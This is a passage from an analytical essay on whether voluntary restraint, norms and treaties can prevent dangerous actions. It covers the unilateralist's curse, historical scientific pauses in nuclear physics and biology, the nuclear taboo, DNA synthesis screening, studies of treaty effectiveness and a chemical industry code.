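A few actors can also decide the outcome without being hostile or selfish. Consider five laboratories that could each publish a dangerous result. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of misjudging this. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse. The same formula gives the chance that at least one person attempts an attack, but honest mistakes are far more common than murderous intentions. If each person has a one in a million chance of attacking, it takes nearly 700,000 people to make an attempt more likely than not, whereas seven people are enough to make a mistake more likely than not if each has a one in ten chance of making one.

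Bostrom and colleagues calculate how quickly the risk grows with the number of actors. If the true value of an action is −1 and the errors in the actors' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Auctions have a similar problem, called the "winner's curse". The winner has bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth, and so may well have paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also starts from the winner's curse.

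One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released some. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, no matter how many other landowners had decided against releasing any.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each take a step alone should become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence, although this may be impossible when the information itself is dangerous. Each can also demand stronger evidence before acting, with the standard rising as more people are able to take the same step. Or they can let the group decide. If the five laboratories hold a majority vote and respect the result, a mistake requires at least three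 of them to misjudge at once. The chance of that is 0.9 percent, compared with 41 percent if each decides for itself. Letting one arbitrarily chosen laboratory decide for all five would reduce the chance to 10 percent.

These figures hold only if the actors make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty study, they are likely to be wrong together, and a vote helps much less.

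Voluntary norms are more likely to work here than against attackers or free riders, because everyone involved wants a good outcome and so has a reason to accept a rule that makes one more likely. But the norm has to tell people to defer to others, not just to act responsibly.

Too much deference can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks better when they turned out to be right. They add that the vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Neither answer shows that conformity is better in general. The case for it is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, because a group that wrongly waits can usually still act later.

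Requiring everyone's consent protects against rash action, but it also lets the most pessimistic actor block an agreement, which is a problem when waiting is the more dangerous choice. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution that the other four support. If five members each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, it will fail 41 percent of the time.

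A vote also works only if everyone who could act alone accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a project to alter the world's climate. Four agree to respect a majority vote, while the fifth votes but will act on its own judgment whatever the result. If each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a beneficial one, the fifth nation's refusal raises the chance that a harmful project goes ahead from 0.9 percent to about 10 percent, even though the other four respect the vote.

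## Has voluntary restraint held for nuclear weapons and biology?

In the spring of 1939, physicists in several countries nearly agreed to keep a dangerous discovery to themselves, but one laboratory refused. Voluntary restraint has been tested several more times in nuclear physics and biology since then. In some cases everyone held back, as far as anybody knows, but in others a single scientist broke the norm openly or a government broke it in secret for many years.

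### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. In January 1939 he learned that scientists had split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, such a bomb might be possible. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried to keep findings on this question out of print.

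Very few people had to cooperate at first, because only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. But both groups believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February to say that some scientists in New York were considering secrecy, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, wrote to Joliot that he too was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

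Fermi had answered Szilard's first proposal with "Nuts!" He thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider scheme in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate.

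Joliot's team refused in early April. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had already reported, wrongly, that a group in Washington had obtained their March result first. Most of these reasons come from distrust, as in the assurance dilemma, and a letter from Fermi supporting the plan might have reduced that distrust.

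Columbia then gave up and published too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Szilard held back one of his papers and persuaded others to do the same. Columbia kept secret a measurement showing that carbon could be used in a reactor. German scientists later mistakenly concluded that it could not, and spent the war short of a much rarer substitute. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing result because they had not noticed its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a committee to review fission papers before journals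 printed them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

Germany was conquering France by then, so the danger was obvious. Breit also relied on a few journal editors, who could stop a paper whether or not its author had joined the pact, and he promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. But the physicists were keeping secrets from an enemy, and several went on to build the bomb. The episode is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves for the sake of their own side, but it provides little evidence of whether rivals can restrain one another.

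### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence is an incomplete explanation because leaders also came to see the weapons as unacceptable. She defines the taboo as a belief that using the weapons is wrong, so non-use alone does not prove that the taboo exists.

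Her main evidence is that states held back when nobody could retaliate in kind. The United States had a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage for about the first ten years of the nuclear age. It did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, or against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

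Tannenwald also points out that nuclear weapons have often failed to deter attacks by states without them. China attacked American forces in Korea, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. A defender of deterrence can reply that threats work only when a country's vital interests are at stake, because nobody believes a threat to destroy a city over a small territory. But this partly supports her point, since one reason nobody believes such a threat is that carrying it out would seem monstrous.

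Leaders may also have held back for reasons other than a taboo or fear of retaliation. They may have had too few bombs, lacked suitable targets or worried about how allies would react. In Vietnam, for example, jungle supply routes were poor targets, and a nuclear strike might have brought China into the war. Tannenwald accepts that such factors mattered and that deterrence explains much of the restraint between the superpowers after the late 1950s. She claims only that the taboo made nuclear use less likely, and that government records show its influence on particular decisions.

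Some of those records support her. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it constrained them. But they may have seen it mainly as a political problem, since using the weapons would have outraged allies and voters, and a leader who expects to win quickly may be willing to accept that outrage.

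### What would the public accept?

If voters regard nuclear use as unthinkable, a leader who considers it faces strong resistance. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans hold this view. Respondents read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on which version of the story a respondent was randomly assigned. Every version predicted the same number of civilian deaths from either strike.

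Just under a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both strikes were equally likely to succeed, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that this aversion depends largely on the weapons' military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could invade or use a nuclear weapon to force a surrender. Three in five Americans would accept the deaths of 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that could kill 20,000 American soldiers, a ratio of 100 civilians for every soldier saved, according to Stanford News (2017). Approval was higher among Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with variations of the same scenario,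 which also found that people differ greatly and that their answers depend on context.

Most Americans who opposed nuclear use in the 2013 experiment seemed to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow. In a 2025 experiment, Sagan and Valentino gave respondents arguments for and against a strike together, as they would hear them in a real debate. Most arguments had little lasting effect, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. The warning about precedent was an exception and lowered support much more than legal or moral arguments did.

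These results count against a strict taboo, in which people reject an act without weighing its consequences. They fit a norm of conditional cooperation much better. People who worry about precedent believe that other countries' restraint depends partly on their own country's. That is a good reason to hold back as long as the others do, but it would lose much of its force once another country had used the weapons.

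Public opinion on nuclear use is mixed outside the United States. In experiments described by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use, even by foreign countries, against imagined targets that had no nuclear weapons. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, from Peace Research Center Prague, reports that Russian approval of nuclear use against NATO countries did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine, despite repeated threats from Russian politicians and commentators.

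Approving of an imaginary nuclear strike is much easier than ordering a real one, and voters do not make the decision, but their views can still matter. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), British parliamentarians and government employees in Britain and the United States were significantly more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons when told that the public supported it.

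The formal agreements around this norm have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons has 75 member states, as nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026) reports, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have tried to restrain research as well as publication. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They replaced the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's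 risk, and recommended that nobody do the most dangerous experiments.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The field was small, its members knew one another, and those who signed the appeal were giving up experiments they wanted to do themselves. The pause also lasted only about seven months, and the meeting offered a way to resume work.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made the Asilomar recommendations mandatory for the scientists it funded, so Asilomar relied on voluntary compliance only briefly. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants after he treated two patients abroad in 1980 with recombinant DNA that he did not have permission to use. Asilomar's organizers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, and serious breaches later occurred in both areas.

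The pause on influenza research began in January 2012, after two laboratories had made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Thirty-nine researchers, including the leaders of both laboratories, promised to stop such work for 60 days while governments and the public discussed it. They extended the pause to about a year, and again nobody is known to have broken it. When they ended it, they said laboratories in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, should keep waiting.

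This pause came too late to control the findings that prompted it. An American advisory board first recommended withholding details of the two studies, then reversed its recommendation, and journals published both in 2012. The researchers also decided when to resume, although an accident would have endangered people who had no say in that decision.

The American government later took a larger role. After accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two other viruses in October 2014, then resumed in December 2017 with a special review process. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments until a new policy was ready. This work requires an expensive laboratory, so a funder can stop most of it by refusing to pay, but a federal refusal does not bind foreign governments or private donors.

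### The gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. Such changes can pass to later generations. An international summit of scientists had said in 2015 that trying this would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also prohibited it, but they carried no criminal penalty.

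Far more people could have broken the norm against creating gene-edited babies than could have built an atomic bomb, because gene editing had become cheap and fertility clinics were common. He Jiankui needed only a small team and some willing couples, and he expected fame. Gossip can enforce a norm only if it reaches people who can act. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some urged him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public.

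After the first births, scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A third child was born from the experiment in 2019, but nobody had publicly repeated it by the end of 2025.

The norm therefore survived the breach, with legal support. It is under pressure again because an American start-up called Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised almost $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. A company with investors has a stronger incentive than most academics to find the procedure acceptable.

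### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, but it was already building a secret weapons programme, using civilian research institutes as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

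The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so other states had to rely on intelligence and chance to detect violations. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The evidence of a secret weapons program became much stronger in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

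Distrust may have contributed to the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials apparently believed that it was continuing in secret. They also saw an opportunity to gain an advantage by secretly keeping weapons their rivals had given up. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded the activity it banned, though one violation doesn't show how treaties usually fare.

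The programme also shows how cooperation within one group can endanger everyone else. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, but the field's openness did not give them a way to expose what colleagues at home were doing. Thousands of people kept the secret, some out of fear and some because they thought they were defending their country.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some companies that sell synthetic DNA to laboratories have for years voluntarily checked who their customers are and whether an order could help someone make a dangerous organism. A company that does this pays for staff and software and turns away some business, while a competitor that skips the checks saves the money. Catastrophic misuse would mostly harm people who are not customers of either company. These incentives may help explain why the industry supports a legal requirement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening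 at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists that support as one reason for the issue's political momentum.

On 5 November 2026 the American government made screening compulsory for part of the synthetic DNA market. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers who screen customers and orders. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on a story in *Science*. The biologist Drew Endy called the change real progress but doubted that the agency carrying it out would receive enough money.

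The rule does not cover privately funded customers or other countries. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the domestic gap by passing legislation that has already been drafted. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins thinks American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers.

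Partial screening gives less protection against attackers who can tell which suppliers would miss a dangerous order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that include more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen and 90 percent of those do it correctly, 72 percent of suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9) and 28 percent would not. Attackers who can identify the 28 percent need only one of them, which makes this a weakest-link problem, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that make those suppliers hard to identify.

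### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that the defences of people, animals and plants might not recognize it, so it could spread without natural limits.

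Some of the people who asked funders not to support work towards mirror bacteria had themselves hoped to create mirror cells. The international scientific community has since taken up the issue, according to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal. Some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

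Nobody had made a mirror organism by July 2026. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports wide agreement that nobody should, but also that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to draw a line between useful chemistry and dangerous steps towards a mirror organism. Two laboratories that sincerely support the norm could still draw that line in different places.

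The mirror-life scientists spoke out at a favourable time, before anyone could create mirror life and while nobody had a finished discovery, a product or a weapon to give up. The influenza researchers paused only after they had their results, and Szilard told a colleague in 1935 that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. The mirror-life norm has not yet been tested by a laboratory that can create mirror life and wants to.

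### What separates the cases?

The table compares the cases by how many actors could violate the norm, how easily others could detect a violation, how strong the temptation was and what supported the norm.

| Case | Actors able to break ranks | Visibility of a breach | Temptation | Backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories | High | Credit and funding | None | One refusal ended it |
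| Fission papers, 1940 | American laboratories | High, since editors saw papers first | Lower, because of the war and delayed credit | Journals | Held after one leak |
| Nuclear non-use | One state, later nine | Immediate | High in some wars | Fear of retaliation, opinion | Held since 1945 |
| Asilomar pause | A small field | Moderate | Moderate, for seven months | Funders, soon afterwards | No known breach |
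| Influenza pause | A few specialized laboratories | Moderate | Moderate, for a year | Funders | No known breach |
| Gene-edited children | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until the births | Fame | Guidelines without criminal penalties | One scientist broke it |
| Biological weapons ban | Many states | Low | Military advantage | Treaty without inspectors | Large secret breach |
| DNA screening | Suppliers worldwide | Low without testing | Lower costs, more sales | American funding rule from 2026 | Incomplete |
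| Mirror-image bacteria | None yet | Uncertain | Low so far | Some funders and scientific bodies | Not yet tested |

Restraint could fail even when few actors were involved. Joliot's laboratory was one of only two doing the crucial experiment, and the Soviet Union was one of a few states able to run such a large weapons programme. Visibility seems to have mattered more. A scientist who wants credit has to publish, which reveals that he broke the pause, and journals or funders can then withhold the reward. He Jiankui revealed his own work because he wanted to be famous. A government that wants a secret weapon has no reason to publish, and a company may not have one either.

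Nine cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes, especially since the factors tend to occur together. The pauses that held were short and visible, and funders supported them, so they provide little evidence about whether people who pay for their own research would follow a norm that requires a permanent sacrifice.

### Luck and the cases nobody sees

These cases are also a biased sample. Historians can only study failures of restraint that fell short of destroying civilization, because nobody would be left to study a worse one. Secrecy can also make norms look more effective than they are. The Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success in 1985, while violations were still hidden, and a norm that seems to be holding today could have a hidden violator too. Norms can also look less effective than they are, because a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous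 idea usually leaves no record.

Nuclear non-use is the most impressive success, but luck may explain much of it. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 2022, American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive did not go on to threaten Crimea. Both figures are judgements, but they come from people with access to secret information, and neither suggests that those people trusted a taboo to prevent nuclear use.

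The long record of non-use is not enough evidence to establish how safe the world has been. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 44 percent (0.99^81). With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, that chance would be 92 percent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, and even that risk adds up to almost 10 percent over a century.

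Restraint has sometimes depended on luck. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. It was luck that Arkhipov was on that submarine rather than one of the three others sent with it.

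Biologists were also lucky that recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than many of them had feared in 1974. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within a few years. The Asilomar pause is good evidence that scientists can keep a short promise to one another, but breaking it might not have caused a disaster.

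## Do treaties and industry codes work without penalties?

There are enough treaties to study statistically, unlike the few cases of restraint in nuclear physics and biology. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies. They searched 24,096 records over ten years, as Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier.

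### What 53 treaties achieved

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The table combines this result with figures from Down To Earth's *More harm than good* on how many treaties had an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty.

| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Intended effects |
|---|---|---|---|
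| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | Not detected |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | Not detected |

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar agreement to lower trade barriers, was associated with benefits beyond trade, namely less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

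To compare outcomes as different as trade and torture, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 has the same Z-statistic as an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1. The pooled results are therefore a better guide to how clearly researchers detected an effect than to how much a treaty changed. In published estimates of the effect on trade, membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, raises trade between members by an average of about 23 percent.

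Failing to detect an effect also does not show that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and they are unrepresentative because researchers study treaties for which they can get data. Governments publish trade figures every year, but nobody can count the wars or weapons that a security treaty prevented. The result is therefore weak evidence that arms control fails.

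The treaty with the worst results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. That is plausible, but almost every country has joined this convention, so there are few non-members for comparison. Results also depend on the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis that found a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination.

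Studies can also overstate a treaty's effect. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that researchers who ignore long-term trends may credit a treaty with improvements that would have happened anyway. K4D's review *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021) found that large statistical studies mostly showed little or no effect, but that their methods were controversial. Case studies, which can follow how local activists use a treaty, were more positive but less systematic.

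### Penalties or socialization?

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The protocol for Hoffman's study, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a plan to compare treaties by enforcement, so the team did not choose this test after seeing the results. But only two treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. If those two did better for some other reason, the finding would have little support.

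Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without formal enforcement. This may be because trading partners can penalize each other informally. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, even without a court order. A government that tortures its own citizens faces no similar retaliation, because other governments would gain nothing by torturing theirs.

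The second finding supports relying on norms. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than those that measured from ratification, when a state formally accepts the treaty, or from its entry into legal force. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that treaties work mainly through socialization, in which, during the negotiations, officials, campaigners and journalists come to expect certain conduct. If treaties worked mainly through legal duties, the effects should have grown once those duties began.

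However, early effects can also come from bargaining. *Before ratification* argues that a state that wants a treaty to take effect may change its policies early to win over influential groups in the partner country. It finds that developing countries adopted car emission standards between signing and ratifying trade agreements with richer countries. Governments may also sign treaties when they were already planning to reform.

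Socialization and penalties could work together. Negotiations could change what governments expect of one another, and penalties could keep those expectations credible after public attention fades. Early effects alone offer little reassurance about a technology that will stay dangerous for decades. Studies of the Convention Against Torture give reason for caution, though they conflict. One found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely.

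Treaties with fewer parties also seemed to have larger effects. Negotiators who need everyone's consent may weaken a treaty until the most reluctant government accepts it, or small groups may consist of countries that already agree. Either way, the pattern suggests that treaties may be less effective for weakest-link problems, which need every country to take part.

### Do states comply because treaties require little?

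The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties for reasons that have little to do with penalties. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous treaties, governments that lack the money or staff to carry them out, and changing social or economic conditions, rather than to deliberate violation. They recommended clarifying the rules, settling disputes, helping weak governments and making every state's conduct visible. They considered sanctions a poor tool because only major powers can impose them alone, and because retaliating over a minor breach can set off a long series of reprisals.

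Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the explanation. They compared states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it now plays easier music. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect others to break. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

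Suppose two rival countries can sign one of four arms treaties. If one country cheats, the other notices after a year and suspends the treaty for a fixed period, after which both comply again. Each country values a gain 5 percent less for every year it must wait. The numbers below are invented.

| Treaty | Yearly gain to each if both comply | Extra gain from cheating for a year | Shortest suspension that deters cheating |
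|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 1 | 1 year |
| Moderate | 5 | 9 | 2 years |
| Deep | 8 | 33 | 5 years |
| Very deep | 10 | 200 | None is long enough |

A country that breaks the deep treaty gains 33, then loses 8 in each of the five years of suspension. Discounted for the delay, those losses total about 34, so cheating leaves the country slightly worse off. A country that breaks the very deep treaty gains 200, which is more than the discounted loss of 190 (10 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05) from losing that treaty forever.

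Now suppose that nobody suspends anything and a cheater loses only 2, from embarrassment. Both countries would keep the shallow treaty and break the other three. If they foresee this, they will sign only the shallow one. An observer would then find perfect compliance without penalties, even though each country gains only 2 a year and could have gained 5 or 8.

Downs and colleagues' tariff model follows the same logic. Sustaining a 5 percent tariff cut required a punishment lasting two periods, and even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

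Downs and colleagues examined American arms agreements for evidence. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for land-based missiles at roughly their existing level. The second allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could comply largely by carrying out their existing plans. But a later treaty, START, cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist, but they doubt that this cut was as deep as it appeared, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

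Downs and colleagues also found deliberate cheating. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. The treaty was ambiguous about what counted as a naval base, but that cannot explain why the ships' sizes were understated. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé had asked what would happen after a violation was detected, and Downs and colleagues think transparency matters mainly because of the response that follows. That may be why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency alone.

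In trade, deeper cooperation came with stronger enforcement. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, under which a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. This fits the argument that deeper cooperation needs enforcement, but it doesn't prove that governments would have refused the lower barriers without penalties.

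Downs and colleagues admit that their reply fails if the important problems are ones where nobody gains by cheating, as when countries only need to agree on a common standard. Dangerous technology seldom poses that kind of problem. A permanent ban on a weapon that might win a war would be a very deep treaty, and a good record of compliance with shallow treaties is no reason to expect states to keep it. But the argument about depth does not answer Chayes and Chayes's valid point that powerful states are hard to punish.

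### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

Treaty members can get around that difficulty by using trade to penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Each country is tempted to stay out and free ride on the others' cuts. The protocol required members to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

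Suppose replacing CFCs would cost a country 5 and losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 20. Without trade measures, the country saves 5 by staying out, however many others join. With them, staying out costs 20 multiplied by the share of its trade that is with members. Joining is therefore better once members account for more than a quarter of that trade, and each country that joins strengthens the incentive for the rest. In this way, trade measures turn the free-rider problem into an assurance dilemma. The United States and Western Europe, whose markets few exporters could afford to lose, joined early, and eventually every member state of the United Nations joined. Countries also had another reason to join, because richer members paid for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals.

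Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol had changed much. They cited two 1994 analyses suggesting that it mostly formalized cuts countries were willing to make anyway, and they noted that most reductions in emissions came before ratification. That may well be true of the first agreement, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. But members later agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely, including in developing countries, so the early years alone cannot show how much the protocol achieved. Substitutes also became available, though, which made the deeper cuts less of a sacrifice.

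The same approach might work for technologies that depend on imported equipment or foreign customers, as with the American rule on synthetic DNA. It would not deter a government that values a weapon more than its trade, and it cannot affect a secret programme until somebody discovers it.

### The chemical industry's code

Companies sometimes regulate themselves through a trade association. Jennifer Nash observes that American associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry had such a reputation after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

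In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a code called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose how much and what kind, so using less office paper might count. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which expelled nobody for poor performance.

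King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used official reports on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous substances. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Of the roughly 1,500 companies in the study, about 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

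Members tended to be large, well-known companies that specialized in chemicals. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had reason to join even if others took advantage of their efforts. But members also polluted more than similar companies outside the association and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Membership could protect such companies, because after an accident they could point to the code as evidence that they had been careful.

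Members then reduced their pollution, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that stricter test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that the code helped, and only tentative evidence that it did harm.

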